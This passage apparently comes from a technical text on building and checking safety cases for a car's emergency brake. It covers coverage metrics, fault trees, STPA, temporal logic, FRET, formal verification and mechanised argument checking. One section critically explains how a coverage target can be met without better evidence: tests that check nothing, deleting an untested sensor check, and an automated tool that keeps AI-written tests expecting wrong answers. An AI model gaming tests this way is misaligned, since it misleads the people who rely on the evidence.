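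An assessor of the brake can't assume that the controller's code is correct, because the safety case has to establish that. Coverage by tests that a model wrote from the code is therefore weak evidence of correctness. DO-178C requires tests to come from the requirements, which gives some protection against this problem whether a person or a model writes them. Newer models may also be better at working out what code was meant to do.

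### Counting situations instead of branches

The brake's detector runs the same arithmetic on every image, with no separate branch for "child at night", so a few images can exercise nearly all its code. Its developers therefore have to measure coverage of something other than code, and the most natural choice is the situations the car will meet.

Scenario coverage applies the general formula to a list of situations:

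scenario coverage = listed scenarios with at least one test / all listed scenarios

A scenario may be an event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, or a combination of operating conditions. The number of combinations grows quickly, so engineers often settle for combinatorial coverage. They choose a small number t and look at every set of t factors:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values present in the data / all possible combinations of t values

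Suppose the brake's engineers list three light levels, two road surfaces, two kinds of pedestrian and two speed bands. That makes 24 complete combinations, but six tests contain every possible pair of values:

| Light | Road | Pedestrian | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Adult | Under 30 km/h |
| Day | Wet | Child | 30–50 km/h |
| Dusk | Dry | Child | 30–50 km/h |
| Dusk | Wet | Adult | Under 30 km/h |
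| Night | Dry | Adult | 30–50 km/h |
| Night | Wet | Child | Under 30 km/h |

The tests cover all 30 pairs of factor values (100% two-way coverage), but only 24 of the 44 triples (55% three-way coverage) and six of the 24 complete combinations. No test has a child on a wet road at night with the car at the higher speed, which may well be the worst case. "Full combinatorial coverage" therefore means little unless the safety case also gives t, the number of factors combined, and lists the factors and their values.

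A program can calculate all these figures from a labelled test log, and an auditor can picture them more easily than a branch count. But one success in each cell is very weak evidence about a failure rate. The denominator also includes only what somebody thought to list, as an operating profile does.

The list is even harder to write for a language model, which accepts any text. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) describes evaluations that combine a range of tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, with a range of qualities, such as fairness and security. An evaluator could report the share of task-and-quality pairs that have a test, but each pair would still include an unlimited number of possible prompts.

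### Counting neurons

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Researchers hoped to use neurons as branches are used in ordinary code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage:

NC(T, t) = number of neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one input in T / number of neurons

where T is the set of tests and t is now a threshold chosen by the tester. In a worked example by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, four of a network's six neurons exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%. Only one exceeds 0.75, which makes it 17%. Across the eight real networks they studied, the average fell from 86% to 1.2% between the same two thresholds, with no change to the tests.

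Early results disagreed about how hard it is to achieve high neuron coverage. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits together covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100%, and adds that unusual behaviour could still be found after full coverage.

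Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage exposes more errors. They used adversarial attacks, which search for tiny changes to an image that make a network misread it, and modified them to activate more neurons as well. They generated 2,095 suites of 100 inputs each this way. Of the 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attacks' success, two were strong and positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

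The negative correlations are weaker evidence against coverage than they appear. The modified attacks had two competing goals, and their average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the researchers gave more weight to activating neurons. Some of that decline may come from the competition rather than from coverage itself. Still, the experiment gives an assessor no reason to treat a high coverage figure as a sign of good tests. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that the faults found in high-coverage testing were probably due to the adversarial search.

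These experiments used small image networks and are now mainly of historical interest, but newer measures also have problems. One, called NLC, avoids the arbitrary threshold by measuring how widely activations vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the original two inputs.

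NLC's designers tried to prevent this by ignoring any input that doesn't raise the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so no score means that testing is complete, even if an auditor can reproduce it exactly.

For language models, there is little evidence either way. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) calls the use of neuron coverage on these models largely unexplored. Many buyers also couldn't calculate neuron coverage. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of an agency buying search drones that use a language model to turn text messages into commands. The agency has no access to the model's internals, so it can test only what the drones do.

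### Reaching the target without better evidence

A developer who has to reach a coverage target can do so without making the system safer. The simplest way is to write tests that run the code without checking its output. Such tests can execute every branch and will pass unless the program crashes.

Developers can also raise coverage by deleting untested code. Suppose the controller has 200 branches and the tests take 190 of them, or 95%. The other ten belong to a check that rejects impossible speed readings, which the test rig can't produce. If the developers delete the check, coverage rises to 190 out of 190, or 100%, but the car loses a protection against faulty sensors.

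Automated test writing can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a tool at Meta that keeps an AI-written test only if it compiles, passes reliably and raises coverage. This rule is reasonable for protecting working code against later mistakes. But if the code is already wrong, the tool discards a test that correctly fails because of the bug and can keep one that expects the wrong answer.

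Mutants partly solve this problem, because a test that checks nothing won't detect them. A program can calculate the mutation score, which is the share of mutants the tests detect, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original code. No program can identify all of those, so somebody has to inspect the undetected mutants or accept an approximate score. The method also requires every test to pass on the original code, which, as Zhao, Zhou and Cohen point out, excludes tests that would reveal an existing bug.

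## From hazard analyses and performance requirements to formulas

Sideclaim C4, that missed braking and needless braking are the only hazards, rests on a hazard analysis. Analysts usually write hazard analyses in ordinary language or draw them as diagrams, and a program can do little with them until somebody turns them into formulas. A fault tree is easy to convert because it is nearly a formula already, but a requirement such as "brake in time for pedestrians" leaves several decisions to the translator.

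### A fault tree as a formula

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough by themselves, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. For the emergency brake, the unwanted event is that the car fails to stop short of the pedestrian. This happens if the detector misses the pedestrian (D), if the controller software fails to command braking (S), or if both brake circuits fail (B1 and B2). With ∨ for "or", the tree becomes

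failure to stop = D ∨ S ∨ (B1 ∧ B2)

A cut set is a set of failures that together cause the unwanted event. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it would also cause the event. The minimal cut sets here are {D}, {S} and {B1, B2}. An auditor can read this list without knowing any logic. Each set with one member contains a failure that nothing else in the car compensates for.

Programs find the minimal cut sets of larger trees with the rules of Boolean algebra. Suppose both brake circuits need the same power supply, and P means that it fails. The brake part of the tree becomes

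(B1 ∨ P) ∧ (B2 ∨ P) = P ∨ (B1 ∧ B2)

The algebra exposes {P} as a single failure that disables both circuits.

To calculate a probability, let D have an illustrative probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, S 10⁻⁶, and each brake circuit 10⁻³. If the circuits fail independently, both fail with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Adding up the minimal cut sets gives

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.02 × 10⁻⁴

The brakes contribute only 1% of this total, but that depends on their independence. The algebra finds a shared power supply only if somebody drew it into the tree, and nobody can list every shared cause. Analysts therefore often assume that some fraction of failures, called the beta factor, affects both circuits at once. If a tenth of each circuit's failures have a common cause, both circuits fail together with probability 10⁻⁴. The other nine tenths still coincide by chance with probability (0.9 × 10⁻³)²,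 or 0.81 × 10⁻⁶. The new total is

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ + 0.81 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.02 × 10⁻⁴

This is roughly double the first figure, and half of it now comes from the brakes. It is just above the two failures in 10,000 demands that C2 allows. Whether C2 is true therefore depends on the beta factor, but double failures are so rare that engineers usually have to base this factor on experience with similar equipment.

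Adding probabilities under an OR gate, as in the step to C2, is safe even if the failures are related, but multiplying them under an AND gate can give too low a result. If we know nothing about how the two circuits' failures are related, the probability that both fail could be anything from zero to 10⁻³.

The AND gate also assumes that one circuit can stop the car in time. If each circuit brakes only two wheels, losing either might lengthen the stop too much. The gate should then be an OR, and the total rises to about 2.1 × 10⁻³, ten times the limit in C2. A program can calculate both versions, but someone who knows the brakes has to choose between them. Neither version can represent a brake that delivers 70% of its force or a detector that responds 0.2 seconds late, because every event in the tree either happens or doesn't.

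### From an unsafe control action to a constraint

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled instead of how its components fail. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that STPA allows for accidents in which components interact unsafely although none of them has failed. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing what each controller acts on and what feedback it receives. Third, they look for unsafe control actions, and finally they work out how each could happen.

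A control action is unsafe only in a particular context, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out. Full braking is right when a pedestrian is ahead and dangerous on a clear road with a lorry close behind. Analysts therefore go through every control action and ask when it would be hazardous. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the possibilities: the action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. Four of these produce the following entries for the brake:

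| Problem | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The controller does not brake when a pedestrian is in the path | It must brake whenever a pedestrian is in the path |
| Incorrect | It brakes hard on a clear road | It must not brake hard when the path is clear |
| Mistimed | It brakes too late for a pedestrian in the path | Braking must reach 80% of maximum within 0.5 seconds |
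| Cut short | It releases the brake while a pedestrian is still in front of the stopped car | It must hold the brake until the path is clear |

The last row describes the rolling car that made C4 false in the first version of the safety case. A fault tree for "failure to stop" can't include it, because the car does stop and nothing breaks. In the fourth step, analysts might find that the fallen pedestrian is below the camera's view, so the controller treats the path as clear.

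The constraints are still English. The third becomes the formula

G (ped → F[0, 0.5] (b ≥ 0.8))

Here G means "at all times" and F[0, 0.5] means "at some moment in the next 0.5 seconds". The quantity b is the braking force as a fraction of its maximum, and ped is true when a pedestrian is in the path.

To use the formula, the engineers must decide whether ped refers to the real pedestrian or to the detector's report. If it refers to the real pedestrian, C5 and C6 are too weak to guarantee the formula, since they allow the detector 0.5 seconds and the controller another 0.1. If it refers to the report, the car can satisfy the formula and still hit someone. At 50 km/h, it could travel 13.9 metres in the half second before the report and the half second after it. Braking at 80% of the dry-road maximum would take another 15.1 metres, for a total of 29.0 metres, and the pedestrian may be only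 25 metres away. Reducing the time limit after the report to 0.2 seconds would reduce the total to 24.8 metres.

There is another gap. F requires 80% braking at only one moment, so a brake that touched 80% and let go would pass. The engineers can close it with U, which means "until", and the car's speed v:

G (ped → F[0, 0.2] ((b ≥ 0.8) U (v = 0)))

Now the brake must stay at 80% or more until the car stops. The formula is more accurate than the original sentence but harder for an auditor to read.

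### What each temporal logic adds

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run of the system as a sequence of steps. Besides G, F and U, it has X, which means "at the next step". The formula G (ped → F brake) requires the car to brake eventually whenever a pedestrian appears, but it sets no deadline, so a car that braked an hour later would satisfy it. No recorded test drive can refute this formula, because the car might still brake after the recording ends. Many tools therefore also accept limits counted in steps, such as F≤5, which means "within five steps".

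Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits in seconds and quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and force. The brake formulas with b and v are in STL. A program can evaluate them directly on the recording of a test drive, or in the car as it drives.

Probabilistic logics such as PCTL add an operator P for how likely something is. If one step lasts 0.1 seconds, an engineer could write

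G (ped → P≥0.9999 [F≤5 brake])

Whenever a pedestrian is in the path, the car must brake within five steps with probability at least 0.9999. One recording can't show whether the car meets this requirement, because the formula covers every way events might continue. To check it, a program needs a model that assigns a probability to each continuation, and those probabilities have to come from evidence such as the detector's test results.

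The position of the probability operator P changes what a formula requires. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) considered putting P in front of the whole requirement, as in P≥0.9999 [G (ped → F≤5 brake)], but decided to apply it only to the response. If a pedestrian steps into the path on only one drive in 10,000, a car with no brakes would satisfy the first version, because the other 99.99% of drives have no pedestrian to brake for.

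### Measuring how close a run came to failing

STL can also give a number, the robustness margin, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. The margin of b ≥ 0.8 at any moment is b − 0.8. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. F takes the largest margin in its time window, and G takes the smallest over the whole run.

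Suppose a pedestrian is in the path from time zero and the brake responds like this:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking force b | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| b − 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The largest margin in the first 0.5 seconds is 0.06. Windows that start later include harder braking, so 0.06 is also the margin of the whole formula. The car met the requirement by a margin of 6% of its maximum braking force. Testers can search for failures with a program that varies the speed, the light or the pedestrian's path, keeps the changes that lower the margin, and continues until the margin turns negative.

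The margin does not measure how close the car came to missing the deadline. If the same response had started 0.1 seconds later, the highest force inside the window would have been 0.74, and the car would have failed with a margin of −0.06.

Mixing units causes more trouble. Suppose the car must also stop at least 1 metre short of the pedestrian, and it stops 1.5 metres short, a margin of 0.5 metres. For both requirements together, the program takes the smaller of 0.06 and 0.5, so braking force appears to be the weak point. If the engineers record force as a percentage, its margin becomes 6, and distance now appears to be the weak point, even though the car did the same thing. Engineers can avoid this by dividing each margin by a typical or tolerable error, but their choice of errors also affects which requirement looks weakest.

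### Requirements in restricted English

Few engineers write temporal logic, and those who do make mistakes. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write in a restricted form of English and generates the formula. A requirement has up to seven fields: the mode of operation in which it applies, a condition, the component, the word "shall", a probability, the timing and the response. The brake's requirement would be

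whenever pedestrian_in_path EmergencyBrake shall within 0.5 seconds satisfy brake_force >= 0.8

This is easy to read, but some of the words have stricter meanings than in ordinary English. "Whenever" applies at every moment the condition is true, while "upon" applies only at the moment it becomes true. If the brake released while the pedestrian was still there, a requirement with "upon" would not call for braking again. If an engineer leaves out the timing, it defaults to "eventually", which sets no deadline.

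Mavridou and colleagues, who added the probability field, collected 391 requirements from published work, a public benchmark and an industrial project on autonomous aircraft. FRET could express 334 of them (85%), including all 21 from the aircraft project. Most of the others needed timing constraints that FRET doesn't support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units".

The translation can be wrong. Mavridou and colleagues tested all 560 combinations of field values on small random models. A separate procedure worked out whether each requirement should hold, and they compared its answer with the result for the generated formula from PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models. This exposed an error they had missed despite their experience with formal logic. If a requirement applied only in a certain mode and the system never left that mode, the generated formula required nothing. They corrected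 it, but random tests can't rule out other errors of this kind.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET on a robot that helps people dress. They started with 146 requirements from an earlier hazard analysis, and after ten weeks they had 117 distinct ones in FRET's language. Some of the originals contained several requirements, and others were duplicates. The work included about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, much of it about what words such as "timely" meant. "Timely" became five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. Detecting possible collisions "with a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9.

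These numbers came from the expert's experience of laboratory experiments, and FRET cannot check them. A robot that missed one in ten possible collisions would satisfy the collision-detection requirement. But an auditor can object to a figure of 0.9 more easily than to "a high level of accuracy".

The translation also turned two different requirements into the same formula. The first was that the robot listen for the user's voice while giving audio feedback, and the second was that it stop the feedback when the user spoke. The formula covers what happens after the robot detects speech, but not whether it was listening. Chakraborty and colleagues linked each formula to its original wording so that a reader could recover such differences.

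FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy a whole set of requirements at once. It found a conflict among the dressing robot's requirements. One made the robot confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Two others made it use a second means of communication before confirming if the speech was incomplete or the room too noisy. These requirements conflict when an ambiguous command comes in a noisy room. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction but did not report whether it worked. The check also showed that the robot's starting state was not properly specified. The check ran out of time on some groups of requirements, and it ignores probabilities.

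### What model checkers and theorem provers return

The formulas become evidence when a tool checks them against a model of the system. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes four projects that passed FRET requirements to model checkers, theorem provers and monitors of running systems.

A model checker explores every reachable state of the model. If the formula is false, the tool can usually return a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that ends in the failure. An engineer can follow these steps without understanding the formula. If the formula is true, the tool returns little more than "true" and the number of states it explored. A theorem prover derives the formula from axioms and definitions, and returns a proof that a program can recheck. Theorem provers can handle models with infinitely many states, but people often have to guide them.

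Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, connected both kinds of tool to safety cases. Their models are in RoboChart, a language that describes a robot's software as states and the events that move it from one state to another. An engineer fills in a template such as "When … occurs, … shall also be seen". A program turns it into an assertion, a formal statement about the model, and the result of the check goes into the safety case under the claim it supports. They tried this on four robots, with 12 assertions in all:

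| Robot | Assertions | Tool | What they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | 3 | PRISM (model checker) | Running out of power and getting stuck |
| Painting robot | 4 | FDR (model checker) | Control of the high voltage that charges the paint |
| Underwater vehicle | 1 | Isabelle (theorem prover) | The safety software never reaches a state in which it can do nothing |
| Laptop maintenance robot | 4 | FDR | Responses to image requests, and planning software that never gets stuck |

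Checking the underwater vehicle required a theorem prover because its model includes real numbers, which FDR can't handle. Isabelle found the proof automatically. For the mail robot, PRISM explored 643,972 states and took about 40 seconds for each of eight offices. Where earlier researchers had written an assertion by hand, the generated version gave the same result.

Yan and colleagues present only passing results, so their studies don't test how well the method deals with failure. If a check fails, their software records this in the safety case, but an engineer has to go back to the model checker to find out why. The method would also save an expert little time on the first check. Filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes, whereas writing an assertion by hand takes 3 to 10 and updating the safety case takes another one or two. The saving comes when the model changes, because the software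 can repeat the checks in the time the tools need to run.

Passing a check can also establish less than the claim it supports. The mail robot's top requirement is that it deliver the mail, but the three assertions deal with its battery. The first requires the probability of running out of power to be below 0.5 at each office separately. A robot that was certain to run out of power could satisfy this if it did so in different places on different days. The second sets a minimum for the average number of moves before the battery is empty. The third requires only that there be at least one possible course of events in which the robot doesn't get stuck. Even together, these assertions don't establish that the robot will probably deliver anything.

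The template for "When … occurs, … shall also be seen" has a more serious gap, which is that its assertions don't force the required event to happen. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. For example, the painting robot can start a fire if its high voltage stays on, so one requirement is that the controller set the voltage to zero when the power supply goes off. The generated assertion only forbids the controller from doing anything else first, apart from receiving the same signal again, so a controller that froze when the power went off would pass. Yan and colleagues have a template that checks for freezing, but they did not use it on the painting robot. They also have a template with a deadline, which the emergency brake would need, but none of the four case studies used it.

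Even when the result "true" is correct, an auditor may still ask why anyone should trust the tool and whether its output supports the claim. Denney and Pai raised both questions in earlier work, *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, and proposed putting the reasoning behind the result into the safety case as well. In their example, the claim was that an unmanned aircraft's autopilot correctly calculated the aileron setting during descent. They rewrote the claim formally, and a tool called AutoCert divided it into smaller statements for theorem provers. Their software then turned the output into a branch of the safety case, with the assumptions and a link to each proof. The auditor can inspect much more this way but also has much more to read.

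### What a verifier can prove about a neural network

The brake's controller has states that a model checker can explore. Its detector is a neural network, which calculates scores from the brightness of thousands of pixels. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that the scores stay within some limit for every input in a region. The most common property is local robustness:

for every image x, if no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, then score(pedestrian) > score(clear road)

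Here x₀ is one particular image of a pedestrian. Testing can sample the region around x₀, but a proof covers all of it.

For example, suppose a network's input x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and its two neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5). The network reports a pedestrian if the score h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.3 is positive. A verifier can first bound each neuron separately. Since h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.1, the score is at least 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. This bound is too loose to prove that the score is always positive, because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which never occur for the same x. The verifier therefore splits the input range at x = 0.5, above which h₂ is positive. The score is x − 0.3 below 0.5 and 0.7 − x above it. Both are at least 0.1 in their part of the range, so the network reports a pedestrian for every x in this range.

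Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided neurons can produce more than a million. Verifiers keep the number down by calculating tighter bounds before they split, but they may still run out of time and return "unknown".

In 2017, researchers at Stanford used a verifier called Reluplex on networks of 300 neurons that advised unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. By the mid-2020s, other verifiers could handle some image networks with millions of parameters. Besides network size, a larger ε makes verification harder because it leaves more neurons undecided. Correct behavior is also harder to specify for a detector that draws boxes around several objects than for a network that chooses one label. Finally, the verifier may model the network with exact arithmetic, whereas the car's processor rounds its results.

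The collision-avoidance networks were easier to specify because their inputs were quantities such as distance and speed. The researchers could write, as a formula, that if another aircraft is close and straight ahead, the network must not advise that the way is clear. Nobody can write a similar formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", which is why engineers train a network on examples instead. The formula would have to cover children, wheelchairs, umbrellas and people half hidden by vans in terms of pixel values.

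Local robustness avoids the problem by relying on a person to decide that x₀ shows a pedestrian. The proof then extends this label to almost identical images. If each pixel of a 100 × 100 greyscale image may change by one brightness level up or down, there are about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ such images, but they all show the same person in the same place. Such a proof could replace sampling in one of the small cells used to estimate a failure rate. It would not support C5 for pedestrians who look different from those in the labelled images.

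Engineers can also define pedestrians through a simulator, with numbers for height, position and clothing, and ask for a proof over ranges of those numbers. The result depends on how closely the simulator's pedestrians resemble real ones. Alternatively, they can treat the network as a component with a known error rate, without analysing its internals. The aircraft project in Mavridou and colleagues' study took a similar approach, with requirements such as detecting an obstruction on the runway with probability above 0.99. The formula is simple, but the evidence for the error rate must come from tests.

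### When a true formula proves too little

A formula of the form G (ped → …) is true of any run in which ped is never true, which can happen by accident. Suppose the engineers define ped as "distance below 25", meaning metres, but the log records centimetres. A pedestrian 20 metres away then has a recorded distance of 2,000, so ped is never true and every test drive passes. The robustness margin does not reveal the mistake, because it looks excellent too. "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the margin is at least 2,000 − 25 = 1,975.

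A program can detect this by counting how often the condition was true in the log, or by checking whether it can ever become true in the model. One of the painting robot's requirements applied only during normal operation, so Yan and colleagues used a separate assertion to establish that the robot could reach that state.

A formula can also differ from its own description. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, modelled a robot that inspects a nuclear store and slows down in "caution mode" if radiation reaches a warning level. They describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers caution mode. The formula is

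P≥1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

where rad = 1 means warning-level radiation and sw = 1 means caution mode. This requires the two to occur together at some point in every mission. In their model, the robot makes at most four moves and has about an 8% chance of a warning on each, so at most 28% of missions include one. The formula is therefore false however well the robot responds. In a store where every mission did include a warning, it would be true of a robot that responded once and ignored every later warning. A formula beginning with G (rad = 1 → …) would be closer to the description. A program that checks only the grammar of the formula would accept either version.

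Proving even the right formula shows only that it holds in the model. For example, the controller with two optional steps can take 0.13 seconds to respond to an awkward image. If its model counts time in steps of 0.1 seconds and always allows the controller one step, a model checker will prove that C6 is true even though the car can miss the deadline. Similarly, "immediately" in the dressing robot's requirements means "in the same step of the model", so proving those requirements doesn't establish that the real robot responds without delay, as Chakraborty and colleagues note. Engineers can compare the model with recordings of the real system, but the comparison covers only the situations they recorded.

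Hazards missing from the analysis have no formula. A program can confirm that every unsafe control action has a constraint, every constraint has a formula and every formula has a result. It can also confirm that the analysts considered each control action under every heading, from "absent" to "cut short". But it takes the list of control actions from the analysts' diagram. If they left out the driver, the table will have no row for the driver's actions, such as pressing the accelerator during emergency braking.

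## Checking by machine whether the conclusion follows

A model checker can show that the controller brakes in time, but that supports only one claim in the brake's safety case. Somebody still has to show that this claim and the others together make the car safe enough. A program can check this part if engineers write each argument step as an implication:

(subclaim ∧ subclaim ∧ … ∧ sideclaim) → parent claim

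The top of the brake's case has two steps:

(C5 ∧ C6 ∧ C8 ∧ C9) → C2

(C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4) → C1

C9 is the sideclaim about grip that the first version lacked. It states that full braking always slows the car by at least 8 metres per second every second. Suppose also that the engineers have now found evidence for C3, the limit on needless braking.

If people accept C3, C4, C5, C6, C8 and C9, a program can derive C2 from the first step and C1 from the second. Many checkers instead assume that C1 is false and look for a way to make all the steps and accepted claims true at once. There is none here, so C1 follows. The argument is valid, but it is unsound on a wet road because C9 is false there.

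If we now delete C4 from the accepted claims, the program finds a combination that works, in which C4 and C1 are false and everything else is true. It returns this combination as a counterexample, which points the engineers to the missing sideclaim.

Deleting C4 from the step itself changes the step to (C2 ∧ C3) → C1, and the program accepts the shorter proof. The program takes the steps as given, so it can't detect a condition that someone forgot to include in one.

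To catch that mistake, the program needs a definition of "safe enough":

- C1: every member of the set Hazards is handled
- C2 → missed braking is handled
- C3 → needless braking is handled
- C4: Hazards = {missed braking, needless braking}

The step to C1 now follows from the definitions, and a theorem prover can derive it by going through the two hazards. Without C4, the set could contain other hazards, so the proof fails. A counterexample would include a third, unhandled hazard with no name, so a person would still have to think of the car that rolls into a fallen pedestrian.

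### Confining judgement to the premises

Rushby used this form in 2010 for a small published safety case with three hazards, and added a way to record human approval. The hazard list depends on a document, so its formula begins with a condition:

good_doc(hazard analysis) → Hazards = {H1, H2, H3}

If reviewers find the hazard analysis adequate, they add the fact "good_doc(hazard analysis)". Until they do, the theorem prover PVS can't use the analysis's list of hazards. When the proof succeeds, PVS can list the facts it used, which gives an assessor an inventory of the human judgements behind the conclusion. If a document isn't in that inventory, that proof did not depend on it.

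Rushby (2013) explains in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* that an assessor can doubt an assurance case's reasoning or its premises. If every interior step is deductive, a prover can remove doubts about the reasoning, and reviewers can concentrate on the evidence and the sideclaims.

Logic and engineering judgement are not fully separated, because some interior steps of the argument depend on judgement. Under one of Rushby's rules, a catastrophic hazard is handled if the developers built the software to integrity level 4, a grade for how strict their process was. This rule doesn't follow from logic alone, and Rushby had pointed out in 2010 that nobody had a clear justification for converting such levels into failure probabilities. Writing the rule down at least lets a reviewer see exactly what is assumed and reject it.

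To make rejection easy, Rushby gives each premise p a switch d:

¬d → p

The prover can use p while d is false. A reviewer who doubts p sets d to true and reruns the proof. In Rushby's example, a reviewer worries that a system's primary and secondary protection might fail together. The developers add this as a new hazard, with a rule that handling each failure separately also handles the joint one. The reviewer switches the rule off, and the proof fails. The developers then cite experience with a similar system, but the reviewer doubts the similarity and switches off this second argument too. The proof succeeds once they agree that at most one of the two arguments can be wrong.

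That last agreement is a very strong premise, because the formula rules out both arguments being wrong. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, both would be wrong 1% of the time. This logic can't express that remaining doubt because it has no numerical measure of confidence.

Switching premises on and off can also leave active premises that contradict each other, and a prover can derive any conclusion from a contradiction. For example, the brake's case might contain both the old list of two hazards and a new document that adds rolling away as a third. If reviewers accept both, the prover can prove that the car is safe and also that it isn't. Rushby therefore wants a program to check the active premises for consistency.

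### Generating the argument from a design

The brake's engineers wrote every claim themselves. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, generate many of the claims from an architecture model, which lists a system's processors, memories, programs and connections. Engineers supply rules about these parts. For example, either of these rules can show that other processes can't alter the memory of process p:

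protected(p) ← p runs on the seL4 operating system

protected(p) ← every process in the same memory as p is memory-safe

The arrow means "if". The second rule produces a subclaim for each process in the memory, so a few rules can generate a large argument. Resolute searches for a proof and displays it as a tree of English sentences, using the wording the engineers attached to each claim.

Gacek and colleagues tried this on a model of a small unmanned aircraft, to show that the software controlling the motors received commands only from the ground station. Resolute followed the connections backwards from the motors, through navigation and telemetry, to the component that decrypts incoming messages. In another version of the model, a radio controller could send commands without decryption. Resolute applied the same rules and marked both the claim and the branch that led to the radio as failed.

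A reviewer might have spotted the extra connection on a small diagram. Automatic tracing is more useful on the aircraft's full model, which had 35 software threads and more than 7,000 lines. Messages could travel in loops in the full model, so the engineers had to write more elaborate tracing rules than the original ones.

When Resolute can't prove a claim, it treats the claim as unsupported rather than false. It also doesn't check whether the rules are correct, so if an engineer wrote a rule that every radio is secure, the claim about the motors might pass again. Gacek and colleagues accept that experts must still review the argument, and they present Resolute mainly as a way to keep the argument consistent with the design.

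### Linking ordinary sentences to proofs

Many claims in a safety case have nothing to do with architecture, and some have no useful formal version. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) presents Isabelle/SACM, which adds a standard vocabulary for assurance cases to the theorem prover Isabelle and lets authors mix ordinary sentences with formulas in one document. An author can write a claim in English and insert a link to a theorem. If the theorem or a cited claim doesn't exist, Isabelle displays an error. After an edit, Isabelle rechecks whatever depends on it.

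Nemouchi and colleagues use the example of Tokeneer, a system that unlocks the door of a secure area. One security requirement specifies which credentials must be present when the door unlocks. They modelled the system's operations and proved that if the latch goes from locked to unlocked, then either the user's token and fingerprint were valid or the token carried a valid authorisation certificate. Isabelle found the proof automatically once they had written the model and the properties it preserves.

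The claim that Tokeneer meets the requirement has three subclaims:

- The model satisfies the formal requirement.
- The model represents Tokeneer correctly.
- The formal requirement means the same as the English one.

The proof supports only the first subclaim. Nemouchi and colleagues leave the other two for people to justify. The second matters because earlier tests by Woodcock and colleagues had provoked anomalous behaviour in Tokeneer's actual software. The third needs care because the English requirement also lets a guard's administrator token open the door, but Nemouchi and colleagues formalised only the part about ordinary users.

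Isabelle/SACM checks only that the linked items exist, and does not prove that the three subclaims imply their parent. The claims are outside Isabelle's logic so that authors can write them in English. For auditors, Nemouchi and colleagues also recorded who produced the proof, when, and with which version of Isabelle. A later paper, *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020), keeps the same kind of record.

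### Proving a pattern of argument once

Researchers at the University of Toronto use Lean, another theorem prover, to check the argument steps themselves. *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) describes software that converts informal claims into Lean statements, divides them into smaller statements and generates proofs that the division is correct. The same group also published *Validating Safety Arguments with Lean* (2021).

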